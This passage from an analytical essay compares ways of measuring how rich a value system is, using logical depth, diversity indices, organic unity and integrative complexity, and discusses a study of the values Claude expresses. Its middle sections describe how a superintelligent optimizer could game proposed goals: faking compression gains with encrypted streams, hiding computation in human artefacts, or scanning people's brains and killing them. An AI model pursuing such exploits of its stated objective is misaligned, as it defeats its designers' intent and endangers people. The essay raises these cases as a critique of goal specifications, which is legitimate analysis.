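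Mondol's own paper defends depth as a measure of value on the grounds that people value things that took great effort to make, such as an autobiography, which requires someone to have lived the life it describes. Mondol cites a study in which complex but non-random images took longer to decompress than plain ones. Showing that people value the slower images more would take a separate experiment. Mondol also says that Jackson Pollock's drip paintings almost certainly come from short, slow programs, but reports no measurements of them. Mondol acknowledges that the definition leaves out an object's cultural setting and the differences between observers.

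One of Mondol's examples is a good argument against the proposal. A string of T zeros is deep whenever the number T is deep, yet Mondol grants that a string of zeros isn't useful. Values can be deep in the same way. Suppose T has a short definition but takes a century to calculate, and an agent ranks outcomes by how close they come to containing exactly T paperclips. If there are enough outcomes to reveal T, the ranking is very deep, even though the agent cares only about the number of paperclips.

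Brown and Ventura apply the approach to ethical systems and legal codes, which are much closer to value systems than paintings are. Their hope is that a deep legal code would condense a large body of cases and reasoning into a small package. An arbitrary code would be shallow, either because it is simple or because it is random. Given a good code and its commentaries, a judge should need little extra information to settle an ordinary case:

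K(verdict and reasons | code, commentaries, evidence) is small

Hard cases would still take a lot of work. They add that brevity alone isn't enough, since "kill all who oppose us" is very brief. They think wise ethics also needs evidence of substantial thought.

They then give counterexamples to their own proposal. Someone could write a program that performs many useless steps and then quickly prints a trivial code. The code would look deep to anyone who didn't know about a faster program, and there is no general method for detecting that one exists. A code's author could also put real effort into rules for situations that never arise, which would make the code deep but useless.

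A monstrous value system can also be deep. Brown and Ventura imagine a program that learns from past cases to settle disputes about slavery. It might summarize those cases elegantly and use sophisticated reasoning to free some people and keep others enslaved. Its scores for value, novelty and typicality would not lead it to question slavery.

Small changes to a code can also greatly affect people without changing its score. If one criminal code sets sentences in days and another sets the same numbers in weeks, every sentence is seven times as long, but the codes are about equally complex. A property code that always awards a disputed house to the wrong party is as complex as one that always awards it to the right party. This is the case of the reversed valuer, and Brown and Ventura compare such a pair to a photograph and its inverse. The only solution they see is to accept only codes that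 agree with existing decisions, which makes it harder for a system to produce anything new.

Brown and Ventura still think the basic idea is sound if people combine it with standards specific to ethics, such as fairness. They didn't build or test a system, and they acknowledge that the proposals they build on didn't include practical implementations either. They suggest simulations, for example of self-driving cars with different ethical rules, but largely leave this for future work. So far, the case for depth as a measure of ethical worth is entirely theoretical, and its supporters have made some of the best arguments against it.

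### When the measure becomes the goal

Several people have suggested giving an AI a goal of this kind. At the Singularity Summit in 2009, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that the best and most moral goal for an AI would be to improve, over time, how well it could compress what it observes. The AI would gain nothing from noise, which is incompressible, or from patterns it already knows, but it would gain a lot from discovering a new law of nature. Schmidhuber thought this goal would lead an AI to do science and create art.

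Yudkowsky answered from the audience that the AI could reach that goal more easily by building devices that choose a random secret key, encrypt a very regular stream of 1s and 0s, and later reveal the key. Suppose the stream is a million 1s. Encrypted, it looks random, so the AI needs about a million bits to store it. Once the device reveals a 128-bit key, "a million 1s, encrypted with this key" is a complete description. The AI gains nearly a million bits of compression without learning anything of interest, and it can immediately repeat the process. The stream's Kolmogorov complexity was low all along, and revealing the key changed only the AI's knowledge of how to compress it.

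A LessWrong post, *Proposal*, suggested a goal based on logical depth for what it called a supercontroller, a machine that is extremely good at achieving whatever goal it has. The aim was to preserve humanity and the continuity of its history, not to create a utopia. The goal was to maximize this ratio:

D(u/h) / D(u)

Here u is a description of the universe at some future time, and h is a description of human history so far. D(u) is the logical depth of u. D(u/h) is its depth relative to h, which is the time a computer that already has h takes to compute u. The author wanted the machine to favour computation that builds on human history and to avoid computation that ignores it.

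Commenters described futures that the ratio might favour. One asked why the machine shouldn't overwrite human brains with a program for solving logic puzzles. The author replied that this would increase D(u), which is in the denominator. The same commenter then suggested that people could become cogs in a giant calculating machine. Another worried that if people do their deepest thinking in pain, the machine would create many people and torture them. A third asked why the machine couldn't scan everyone's brain, store the scans on a secure hard drive and kill everyone. The author compared such storage to freezing patients until there is a cure, and said it would still count as maintaining human existence.

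A more technical counterexample involved a one-time pad, a code in which the sender scrambles a message with a random key of the same length. Without the key, the result looks like noise, which is shallow, but with the key it may be deep. A machine could use details of human culture as the key and hide deep calculations in small changes to human artefacts. D(u/h) would then be high and D(u) low, so the result would score well on the ratio. The author answered that human history is deep, unlike a random key, but agreed that something was seriously wrong with the formula.

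The ratio was in fact close to the opposite of what the author wanted. It is highest when knowing human history is no help at all in computing the future. The author concluded as much in the comments, and a follow-up post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, replaced the ratio with a difference:

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

This is the computing time saved by starting from human history, h, which the post describes as a record of humanity's physical state, including DNA, brains, culture and technology. Human values would be somewhere in that record, so the author didn't think anyone needed to identify them first.

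To compare the formulas, suppose that human history has a depth of 1,000 units and that depths simply add up, as the author assumed for the sake of intuition:

| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human civilization continues | 1,500 | 500 | 0.33 | 1,000 |
| Something unrelated replaces humanity | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1 | 0 |
| A machine scrambles h over and over | 1,500 | 500 | 0.33 | 1,000 |
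| Only an archive of h remains | 1,001 | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The difference correctly puts the unrelated future last, but it can't separate the other three. By the author's rough inequality, D(u/h) is greater than D(u) − D(h), so the difference can't exceed the depth of human history. A future can reach that limit if it can't be computed quickly without first computing h. A flourishing civilization might meet this condition, but so would a hard drive holding a complete copy of h.

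The scrambling machine comes from a commenter who said the goal would just apply a hash function to h repeatedly. The output would take a long time to compute even with h, and longer without it. The author wondered whether the output would count as random, and therefore shallow. A short output would, because a program could print it directly, but a stream much longer than the shortest description of h would not.

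Another commenter expected the goal to depend on some irrelevant small-scale property of matter, much as physical entropy depends far more on temperature than on objects and people. The commenter also thought that the shortest computation from one state of the universe to another would bypass human brains, because brains are inefficient computers. In reply, the author proposed measuring depth on a simulator of physics, which no computer inside the universe could outrun, and accepted that minds might move to more efficient hardware.

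Someone else imagined people drugged and kept in pods while recordings fed them carefully chosen information about the universe, and also pointed out that the proposal depended almost entirely on h. If the programmers could specify everything important about humanity, they could tell the machine directly not to let it disappear, and it wasn't clear what depth added.

Without h, "the deeper the better" is a very short utility function. No program can compute depth exactly, but one that approximates it by checking only programs up to a fixed length, for a fixed time, would be short. Its K(U) could be about as low as the paperclip counter's, even if its optimum were a universe of extremely intricate structures. Adding h makes the function much longer, but nearly all of the extra bits are a historical record, and K(g | h) is still small. Measured by logical depth, however, the short function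 would probably count as one of the richest value systems anyone has proposed, because ranking outcomes by their depth takes an enormous amount of computation, which likely makes the ranking itself very deep.

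## The diversity of what is valued

A value system could take a thousand pages to describe and still concern only pebbles. Counting the different things it favours seems to avoid this problem, but "diverse values" can mean either that an agent values many things for their own sake or that it favours varied outcomes. An agent can have one kind of diversity without the other. A stamp collector who wants one stamp from every country has a single interest, but needs about 200 kinds of stamp to satisfy it. A woman who loves music, justice and her garden has several interests, though she may be happiest when every day is the same.

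### Is pleasure one value or many?

Counting values requires a rule for when two values are the same. Pleasure appears once on Frankena's list of goods. But eating chocolate, hearing a fugue and getting into a hot bath are pleasant in different ways, so someone could list each pleasure separately, and then divide the pleasure of chocolate into those of dark and milk chocolate.

*Complexity of value* tests freedom by asking whether there is a better way to get the happiness it brings. The same test might work for pleasures. If music matters only as a source of pleasure, a person should be willing to give it up for food that provides slightly more pleasure. If she refuses, music and food count as two values. However, she may refuse because she doubts that the food will still be as pleasant the hundredth time. To rule that out, we have to hold the total amount of pleasure fixed. This requires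 a common scale for the pleasures of music and food, and anyone who has such a scale has more or less decided already that pleasure is one value.

### Five values or 3,307

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a count of values can vary when the data stay the same. It examines which values Claude, an AI assistant made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic, expresses in ordinary use. The researchers took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and used a language model to discard those that mainly concerned facts, which left 308,210. Another model identified considerations that seemed to guide Claude's answers and gave each a label of one to four words, such as "intellectual curiosity".

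This produced 3,307 different labels. The researchers then used software to sort labels with similar meanings into 266 groups, those groups into 26 larger ones, and those into five: practical, epistemic (to do with knowledge), social, protective and personal values. They edited the names by hand.

The number five came from the researchers, who chose in advance to have four levels with five groups at the top. A formula then set the number of groups at the two levels in between. With these settings it gives about 380 and 44, though the final numbers were probably lower because the procedure also merges nearly identical groups. If the researchers had asked for eight groups at the top, the analysis would have reported that Claude has eight main kinds of value.

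Each level has an obvious flaw as a way to count values. The lowest has separate labels for personal autonomy, team autonomy, patient autonomy and learner autonomy. A doctor who simply respects other people's choices might express all four in a week, so counting labels partly counts the situations she is in. The top level puts pleasure in the same group as artistic expression and spiritual fulfilment, so pleasure isn't counted as a separate value.

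Psychologists' lists of human values also vary in length. Milton Rokeach's has 36 and Shalom Schwartz's has between 10 and 19, depending on the version. Huang and colleagues think that every value on both lists has one or more equivalents in their classification. Schwartz's "stimulation", for example, corresponds to a group for curiosity and another for playfulness. A longer list may therefore divide the same values more finely.

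Checking the labels against the conversations doesn't solve this problem. Human reviewers of 80 conversations agreed with the labels for Claude's values in 98.8% of cases, but two accurate labels can refer to the same value. The ten most common labels for values that users stated include both "clarity" and "clear communication", and both "accuracy" and "precision".

The study also counts many things that an agent needn't value for their own sake. Its definition of a value covers any consideration that guides an answer, including thoroughness and clarity, which people usually want as a means to something else. If a user asks Claude for a prayer, the labeling model may list religious devotion among Claude's values, but Huang and colleagues say it isn't clear whether Claude holds such a value. So although the 3,307 labels are a good record of what Claude's answers expressed, their number is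 a poor estimate of how many separate ends Claude has.

### Weighing as well as counting

A plain count of values ignores how much each one matters. Suppose a man gives money a weight of 0.97, and his health, his brother and football a weight of 0.01 each. He has four values, but it would be odd to call them as diverse as those of someone who cares about all four equally.

Ecologists have the same problem with a forest in which nearly every tree is a beech. Their usual solution starts from Shannon entropy, which is high when the weights are evenly spread and low when one of them dominates. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), recommends converting it into an effective number, the number of equally common species that would have the same entropy. For weights p₁, p₂ and so on, the effective number is:

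D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The man's large weight contributes 0.97 × 0.030, or about 0.03, to the entropy, and each of the three small ones contributes 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.046. The total is about 0.168, so he has exp(0.168), or about 1.2, effective values, while four equal weights would give exactly 4.

Entropy is converted to an effective number because it grows too slowly to measure diversity directly. A forest with 16 equally common species seems twice as diverse as one with eight, but its entropy is 4 bits instead of 3. Jost compares treating entropy as diversity to using the radius of a sphere in place of its volume. If someone with 16 equally weighted values lost half of them, the entropy would fall by only a quarter, but the effective number would fall by half.

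There is more than one effective number, however, because we can choose how much attention to pay to small weights. A parameter called q controls this. When q is 0, the measure is a plain count, and when q is 1, it is the formula above. Higher settings give more influence to the largest weights, and when q is infinite, only the largest one matters. The table compares the man who loves money with a woman who cares equally about three things:

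| Weights | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 4 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

His values are more diverse than hers when q is 0, and less diverse at the other three settings. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) makes the same comparison between two communities of birds. It describes q as a "viewpoint parameter" and recommends calculating the diversity for every q. If one community scores higher at every q, it is more diverse from every viewpoint. Otherwise, which community counts as more diverse depends on how much importance is given to rare species.

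Weights are harder to define for values than for trees. Suppose someone's utility is the number of books she reads plus the number of hours she spends with friends. The weights are equal, so she has two effective values. If we measure her time with friends in minutes, each minute is worth a sixtieth of a book. The weights become 60/61 and 1/61, and the effective number drops to about 1.09, although her preferences are the same.

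One solution is to weight each good by how much a person's utility changes between the good's worst attainable level and its best. The result is then the same whether time spent on a good is measured in hours or minutes. But the weights depend on what is attainable, so someone who values reading would be measured as having less diverse values in a town with no library, even if she cared about the same things.

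In *Values in the Wild*, the obvious weight for each value is how often it appears. The five top groups account for 31.4%, 22.2%, 21.4%, 13.9% and 11.1% of all mentions, which makes 4.7 effective values. The effective number of single labels can't be calculated from the published percentages for the ten most common ones alone, but it is at most about 965. Those ten account for about 31% of mentions, and the effective number would be highest if the other 3,297 labels shared the rest equally. Weighting therefore corrects for the dominance of a few labels, but the result still depends mainly on how finely the values are grouped.

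Weighting values by how often they appear can also understate their importance. Claude strongly resisted what a user wanted in only 3.0% of conversations, typically when the user wanted harmful or unethical content. Preventing harm may have decided the response in many of those cases, but a value that rarely comes up gets a low weight even if it is decisive when it does.

Counting values and weighting them by frequency can even give opposite rankings of diversity. Huang and colleagues found 3,307 values for Claude and 2,483 for its users, yet they describe the users' values as more diverse, because a few labels such as "helpfulness" and "professionalism" dominate Claude's list, while the users' values are more evenly distributed. The two totals aren't really comparable, since the researchers inferred Claude's values from its behaviour but, for privacy reasons, counted only the values users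 explicitly stated.

### Near-duplicates

Effective numbers make it easy to see how much the choice of units matters. Jost points out that if we divide every species into males and females and count each sex as a species, the effective number doubles, whatever the original frequencies were. He considers this a natural property of a diversity measure. When the measure is applied to values, it means that anyone can double a score by splitting each value in two, for example by counting its morning and evening halves as separate values.

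Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity* (2012), remove this loophole by taking account of how similar the species are. They object that the usual measures rate six species of barnacle as highly as six dramatically different species. In their method, each pair of species i and j gets a similarity Zᵢⱼ between 0, for nothing in common, and 1, for identical. The next step is to calculate how ordinary each species is, meaning its average similarity to an individual picked at random:

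(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

With q set to 1, the diversity is then:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln (Zp)ᵢ)

If different species have nothing in common, (Zp)ᵢ is just pᵢ and this is the same formula as before.

Suppose a boy cares equally about chocolate, cake, biscuits and friendship. Let the similarity between any two of the sweet things be 0.9, and between friendship and each of them 0. The ordinariness of chocolate, cake and biscuits is then 0.25 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 0.7 each, and that of friendship is 0.25. The diversity is about 1.85, a little under two values, which seems right for someone who cares about sweet things and friendship. If ice cream replaced friendship, with a similarity of 0.9 to each of the other sweet things, the diversity would fall to 1.08.

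Splitting a value, such as enjoying coffee, into morning and evening halves no longer raises the score much. The score stays the same if the halves are identical. If their similarity is 0.95, perhaps because coffee is slightly better in the morning, the original value counts as 1.03 values.

The method can also help choose a level of grouping. *The Leinster-Cobbold diversity index as a criterion for sub-clustering* (2025) describes a procedure that splits the more diverse group in a classification and calculates the diversity of the new classification. Applying it to Claude's values could show that one of the five top-level groups is much more mixed than another, but someone would first have to specify how similar the values within each group are.

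### Who sets the similarities?

Leinster and Cobbold let the user choose how to measure similarity. An ecologist can measure genetic diversity by comparing species' genes, or functional diversity by comparing what the species do. Biologists can observe both, and those who disagree about which to use can calculate both measures. It is much less clear what we should compare to determine how similar two values are.

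With two equally weighted values, the diversity is 2/(1 + Z), where Z is their similarity. For the pleasures of music and food, a hedonist who thinks pleasure is always the same thing would set Z to 1, giving a diversity of 1. Someone who thinks the two pleasures have little in common might set Z to 0.2, giving a diversity of 1.67. The measure improves on counting by allowing answers between one value and two, but people still have to decide for themselves how similar the pleasures are.

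We could get the similarities from a classification. Leinster and Meckes suggest this for species when there are no better data, for example with a similarity of 0.8 for two species of the same genus, 0.5 for the same family and 0 otherwise. The four kinds of autonomy in Claude's answers would then have a high similarity to each other if they were in the same small group. But software formed those groups from the meanings of the labels, so the score would partly measure how people use English words.

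We could also call two values similar if they rank outcomes in nearly the same order. This doesn't require anyone to judge meanings, but it depends on which outcomes are compared. If the outcomes with more friendship are always the ones with more pleasure, friendship and pleasure look like one value. Adding an outcome in which people take a pleasant drug and never see their friends would make the two rankings differ.

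People may also find their own values more diverse than other people's. Suppose the elaborate arbitrary valuer has 500 rules about pebbles. A human would probably set the similarities between these rules close to 1 and conclude that the valuer has little more than one value. The valuer might reply that music and painting are nearly the same, since both arrange patterns for the senses, whereas a rule about the size of a heap and a rule about its distance from the river have nothing in common. A measure that depends on such judgements can't show a doubter that human values are more diverse than pebble values.

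All these measures give the reversed valuer the same score as the plural valuer, provided that two things count as equally similar whether someone loves or hates them. Hating knowledge, friendship and beauty involves as many concerns as loving them, with the same weights.

### Complex values and monotonous outcomes

Even if we agreed on how diverse an agent's values were, we couldn't infer that it would create a varied world. Wei Dai warned against assuming that complex values must lead to complex outcomes. He imagined an alien who has all the values of a typical human being but also wants to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to produce pleasure and nothing else. This matters far more to the alien than all his other goals combined. While he has no feasible way to do it, he is hard to tell apart from anyone else. But if he passes on his values to a superintelligent AI, the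 universe will end up rather simple, although his utility function is as complex as a human being's.

Dai thought that human beings might turn out to be like the alien. The resources of a galaxy would easily satisfy most of their desires, and perhaps only a few desires would keep using more. Suppose that friendship, knowledge and beauty each provide 10 points per unit of resources, up to a limit of 10 units, and that orgasmium provides 1 point per unit without limit. Someone with 30 units will spend 10 on each of the first three and none on orgasmium. Someone with the same values and a million units will spend 999,970 of them on orgasmium. If we weight each thing by its share of resources, the effective number of things in the world falls from 3 to barely more than 1.

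Dai suggested that if human values work this way, an AI with only the few unlimited desires could obtain nearly everything people want. In the example, it would fall short of the best plan by only 270 points out of just over a million. He pointed out that this assumes the values are added together. If pleasure were instead multiplied by the score for friendship, an AI that ignored friendship would get nothing, even though its use of resources would be almost the same as in the best plan. Dai wasn't sure whether human values were like this, and he worried that people might use his argument to justify devotion to "One Great Moral Principle".

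Simple and complex utility functions can each have varied or monotonous optima:

| | Varied optimum | Monotonous optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Simple function | "as many different kinds of music as possible" | the paperclip counter |
| Complex function | a plural valuer who gets bored easily | Dai's alien |

Some of Dai's readers thought people more often make the opposite mistake of assuming that a complex outcome must come from complex values. Winning at Go is a simple goal, but programmers have written very elaborate software to achieve it. Filling the universe with orgasmium would involve interstellar travel, nuclear fusion and perhaps wars with other civilizations. A simple goal can therefore require a great variety of means without the agent valuing that variety. If the agent had a button that turned everything into orgasmium, it would press the button and skip the rest.

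There is also a limit on how complex the optimum of a simple function can be, in Kolmogorov's sense. A program can go through a finite list of outcomes, calculate the utility of each, and print the first one with the highest utility. Therefore:

K(optimum) ≤ K(list of outcomes) + K(U) + c

A universe with a billion kinds of music may have a short description if a short rule picks it out from an easily described list. Its music is still varied, which is what matters to someone who wants to hear different things. If many outcomes tie for best, an agent that chooses among them at random may get one with a much longer description than the one the rule picks.

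### A random ranking looks diverse

The random ranker does well if we measure the variety among an agent's favourites, which might seem more practical than counting its values because we can just look at the top of its ranking. Suppose that its 1,000 outcomes fall into ten kinds of 100 each, such as outcomes with a lot of music, sport, or scientific discovery. The chance that a particular kind is missing from the random ranker's top ten is about 35%, so its ten favourites cover about 6.5 of the ten kinds on average. A person whose ten favourite outcomes all involved music and science would look narrow by comparison.

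The random ranker looks even more diverse if we examine more of its list. Its top 100 will almost always cover all ten kinds, in roughly equal numbers. As with Kolmogorov complexity, random preferences score high even though nothing connects them.

The random ranker would not necessarily create a varied world, because an agent that can get whatever it wants brings about only its first choice, which belongs to one kind.

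A better test for a taste for variety is whether the agent prefers something new to more of the same. Suppose the outcomes are record collections. Someone who has five jazz records and wants variety should usually prefer a folk record to a sixth jazz record, even if she likes jazz slightly more. The random ranker will put the collection with the folk record higher only half the time.

### Wanting variety and having various values

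An agent with several values doesn't necessarily want variety. Suppose a woman values each hour she spends on knowledge at 3 points, on friendship at 2, and on beauty at 1, however many hours she has already spent on each. The weights are ½, ⅓ and ⅙, so she has about 2.75 effective values. But her best plan is to spend all her time on knowledge, because an hour of anything else is worth less.

Her plan changes if each extra hour she spends on a good adds less value than the last. If the points rise with the logarithm of the hours, she should spend half her time on knowledge, a third on friendship and a sixth on beauty, which makes her life exactly as diverse as her values. Whether several values lead to a varied life therefore depends on how quickly extra time on each one loses value, and a list of values and weights doesn't include that.

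Someone can also choose variety without having several values. Most people would rather have several good dishes for dinner than only their favourite ice cream. That may be because the tenth scoop is much less pleasant than the first, in which case they value only pleasure and are getting as much of it as they can. If a pill could make every scoop as pleasant as the first, a person who wanted only pleasure would take it and eat nothing but ice cream, while a person who valued variety for its own sake might still order the other dishes.

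What an agent makes or does is not a reliable guide to the diversity of its values either. In a LessWrong discussion of these questions, one person argued that companies that maximize profit tend to specialize in a few products, and that maximizing therefore leads to simple values. Another replied that people specialize in order to trade. A baker makes only bread, but he sells it to buy shoes and concert tickets.

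A single value, the desire for variety, may determine most of the variety in the future that someone's values would produce. If someone has 20 values, adding a liking for novelty raises the count only to 21, but it could change a future in which the same afternoon repeats endlessly into one in which every afternoon is different.

An agent could also value only variety. Its utility function could be the diversity formula applied to everything in the world. This function would be short apart from the table of similarities. Leinster and Meckes prove that, for any list of species and their similarities, at least one mixture maximizes diversity for every value of q at once. Such a mixture often has unequal shares. In a pond with two very similar species of frog and one species of newt, equal shares would make two-thirds of the animals frogs, so the most diverse pond has more newts than either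 kind of frog.

Sometimes the most diverse mixture leaves out a species. Suppose the world's music consists of jazz, rock and jazz-rock fusion. Fusion has a similarity of 0.8 to both jazz and rock, which have a similarity of 0.3 to each other. With equal amounts of all three, the diversity (with q set to 1) is about 1.33. With half jazz and half rock, it is about 1.54, which is the maximum. An agent that wanted only diversity would therefore get rid of fusion. A plural valuer who loved fusion would want to keep it, even if that made the world's music less diverse.

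Such an agent would also be indifferent to quantity. Leinster and Meckes explain that diversity depends only on proportions, so if half of a well-mixed forest burns down, its diversity stays the same. The agent would have no reason to put out the fire. Since the formula applies to any collection of things, the agent would also welcome a new disease as readily as a new kind of music, if both were equally unlike what was already there.

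## Variety held together: organic unity and hierarchies of ends

Some philosophers think that richness is variety in which many different parts form a single whole. An orchestra has this kind of variety because its players depend on one another. The lamps and saucepans in a junk shop have only the shop in common, yet a diversity formula based on entropy would rate the shop above the orchestra if it contained more kinds of thing.

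### Nozick's degree of organic unity

The American philosopher Robert Nozick built a theory of value on this idea in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He took the term "organic unity" from biology. Unlike a heap, which "just lies there like a lump", an organism has parts that regulate one another, and the whole survives even as the parts change.

Wang (2007), in *A Philosophical Investigation of the Myth of Organic Unity*, quotes Nozick's two rules for comparing organic unity. If two things are equally unified, the one with more diverse parts has more organic unity, and if they are equally diverse, the one with more tightly connected parts has more. Scoring well on both is hard because diverse material is harder to unify.

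Nozick proposed that a thing's intrinsic value, its value apart from what it leads to, is its degree of organic unity. He would have been more than happy if this explained 90% of the differences in intrinsic value, and thought 60% would be a good start, but he never measured the percentage. His evidence was how people rank things. They prefer paintings that unify varied material to monotonous ones, prefer Newton's theory to Kepler's, and value human beings above worms. The Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) calls this evidence "underwhelming" because Nozick made no systematic survey and didn't discuss contrary views. It also objects to using organic unity to compare the worth of human lives.

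In a value system, the parts are the things a person cares about, and a coherent plan of life could unify them. But Nozick gave no formula for combining diversity with unity, and two formulas that both satisfy his rules can rank the same systems differently. Suppose one value system has a diversity of 10 and a unity of 2, and another has 4 of each. If we multiply diversity by unity, the scores are 20 and 16, so the more diverse system ranks higher. If we multiply diversity by the square of unity, the scores are 40 and 64, so the more unified system ranks higher.

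Simon Hailwood similarly complained that Nozick doesn't explain in enough detail how unity and diversity are related. Wang answers that vagueness matters only if it prevents people from using the theory in ethics. But the vagueness does prevent them from ranking two value systems when one is more diverse and the other more unified.

Organic unity also depends on which connections count toward it. In one of Nozick's examples, a phonograph record has the same structure as the performance it records, with a pattern in the groove for each pattern of sound. Yet the performance has a high degree of organic unity, and the record, as a physical object, doesn't. Kolmogorov complexity would give the two nearly the same score if a short program could convert one into the other. To apply Nozick's measure to values, someone first has to decide which connections between a person's concerns add to organic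 unity, as those between the notes do.

### Moore's organic wholes

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore had used similar language in 1903 for a different claim, that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) gives Moore's example of someone conscious of a beautiful object. Moore thought that a beautiful object nobody sees and bare consciousness each have little value, but that consciousness of beauty is worth far more than the sum of those two values.

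Moore's claim is about how values add up, and it doesn't require much diversity. It also allows a whole to be worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose one person's suffering is worth −5 and another person's pleasure is worth 3. If the second person is enjoying the first one's suffering, simple addition gives −2, which implies that the gloating makes things better. Moore thought the whole was at least as bad as the suffering alone, or −5 at best.

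Thomas Hurka's *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* distinguishes two ways to reach that result. In Moore's version, the pleasure is still worth 3, but the combination adds a value of its own, here −3 or lower. In the version Christine Korsgaard defends, parts can change in value when they enter a whole, so pleasure in someone's suffering may be worth zero or less. Either version can give the right answer about gloating, but only to someone who already thinks gloating is bad. Moore's principle lets the value of a whole differ from the sum of its parts' values, but doesn't specify by how much or in which direction, so it can't serve as a measure.

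### Hurka's hierarchies

Hurka came closer to a measure in *Perfectionism* (1993). Perfectionists of his kind think a good human life develops human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that many of them count developing rationality as a good because rationality is essential to being human. Hurka argued that if rationality is what matters, we should grade people's beliefs and ends by their form, not their content.

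He used two formal properties, extent and dominance. The extent of an end is how much space and time it covers and how many objects it involves. Its dominance depends on how many other ends the person has organised under it.

Suppose that Ada and Ben each have seven ends. Ada's are:

- to open a village school
  - to put up a building
    - to buy land
    - to raise money
  - to find a teacher
    - to furnish a house
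    - to learn what other schools pay

A simple way to count dominance is to give each end one point for every end below it, at any level. The school gets 6 points, the building and the teacher get 2 each, and the other four ends get none, for a total of 10. Ben has seven unrelated ends, including seeing an eclipse and mending a clock, so he scores 0. Ada's main end also has more extent, since a school could serve hundreds of children for decades, while an eclipse lasts a few minutes.

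The shape of the hierarchy matters too. If Ada's other six ends were all directly under the school, her total would be only 6. If all seven formed a chain, each serving the one above it, the total would be 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21. On this simple count, seven tiny steps in bending a wire would score twice as much as the plan for a school. Hurka could avoid this by counting kinds of end, so that more varied hierarchies are worth more. Wang reports that Hurka described his ideal as "unity-in-diversity". But someone then has to decide when two ends are of the same kind, which is as hard here as it was for counting values.

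Most of Ada's ends are means to the school, and she would drop them if a school appeared overnight. Counting them makes sense for Hurka, because he was grading how well people use their reason, and planning is a use of reason. As a measure of values, however, this gives the paperclip counter far too high a score. If it ran mines, power stations and a bank, it would have an enormous and varied hierarchy of ends while caring only about paperclips.

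Leaving out the means creates the opposite problem. None of the plural valuer's goods is under another, so she scores 0, like Ben. She could put one good life at the top, with all her goods as parts of it, but Ben could also write "do everything on this list" above his seven ends and gain 7 points. A top end should presumably count only if it helps explain why the person has the ends below it.

### What people enjoy

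The political philosopher John Rawls gave the name "Aristotelian Principle" to the claim that, other things equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when they use more of an ability or use it in a more complex way. This is a claim about motivation, though it is easy to mistake for one about value. *Aristotelian principle* (2015), a reference entry, repeats his example that people who can play both chess and checkers tend to prefer chess.

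If Rawls is right, even someone who values only pleasure has a reason to take up complicated activities. That doesn't make complicated activities good. A forger, for example, may enjoy his work because banknotes are difficult to copy.

Wang uses the principle to give organic unity a place in R. M. Hare's utilitarianism, on which we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. In Wang's example, some parents encourage their children to visit art museums, while the children down the street play the video game *Doom*. The museum offers more organic unity, but on Hare's theory this justifies the visits only to the extent that they lead to greater satisfaction of preferences than playing *Doom* would.

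### Complex reasoning and the slavery debate

Integrative complexity is a psychological measure of variety and order in what people say and write. It combines differentiation, which is recognizing several sides of a question, with integration, which is connecting them. Trained coders score each passage from 1 to 7.

Suppose a town is considering a road through a wood. A speaker who says that only a fool would build it gets a 1. Someone who recognizes that the road would shorten the trip to the hospital but destroy part of the wood gets about a 3, for differentiation without integration. A 5 requires some connection between the two considerations, such as an argument that a narrower road would give up a little speed to save most of the trees. A 7 requires a broader principle that organizes several such connections. Passages that fall between these levels get even numbers. Coders score the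 structure of the reasoning, so a speaker whose conclusion is wrong can still get a 7.

Tetlock (1984), in *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons*, scored confidential interviews with 89 members of parliament for complexity. Moderate socialists discussed policy in more complex terms than moderate conservatives, who scored higher than extreme conservatives and extreme socialists. The two extreme groups didn't differ significantly.

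The psychologist Philip Tetlock explained differences like these with his value pluralism model, which says that people reason in more complex ways when an issue sets two of their values against each other and they hold both strongly and about equally. For example, a politician who cares about both equality and economic freedom has to think harder about taxes than a politician who cares about only one of them.

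Tetlock, David Armor and Randall Peterson tested the model on American politics before the Civil War in *The Slavery Debate in Antebellum America* (1994). They compared the reasoning of prominent figures from four camps:

- abolitionists, who wanted to end slavery;
- free-soil Republicans, who would tolerate it in the South but wanted to stop it from spreading;
- Buchanan Democrats, who would also allow it in new territories;
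- the most committed supporters of slavery, who were willing to break up the Union to keep it.

The two middle camps scored higher than the two at the ends. By this measure, the abolitionists therefore reasoned less complexly than people who were willing to let slavery continue.

This is what the value pluralism model predicts. An abolitionist who thought that the freedom of slaves outweighed everything else faced no hard choice. The politicians in the middle also gave weight to peace, the survival of the Union and the property claims of slaveholders. A better person would have given those property claims no weight, so here an extra consideration made the reasoning more complex and the values worse. A low score wasn't a sign of good values either, since slavery's fiercest defenders also had low scores.

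The study is weaker evidence about whole value systems. An abolitionist could have cared about as many things as anyone else and seen no conflict between them on this issue. According to *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), a review of more than 30 years of research, integrative complexity describes someone's thinking in a particular situation and isn't a stable trait. A speech is also meant to persuade, so a campaigner may leave out complications he knows about. The result does count against the assumption that the side with the more complex reasoning has the better values.

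### The test cases and an elaborate cruelty

The random ranker fails Nozick's test because its preferences are varied but nothing connects them. The ranking based on the digits of π also fails, even though a single rule produces it. Nozick required the unifying relations to depend on what the parts are like, and the digits of π have nothing to do with what the outcomes contain.

The paperclip counter is completely unified but has almost no variety to unify. The plural valuer does much better, even without a single end at the top. Nozick accepted that some values may always conflict, but thought that each person could still arrange them in their own pattern, which can include trade-offs between values such as friendship and knowledge.

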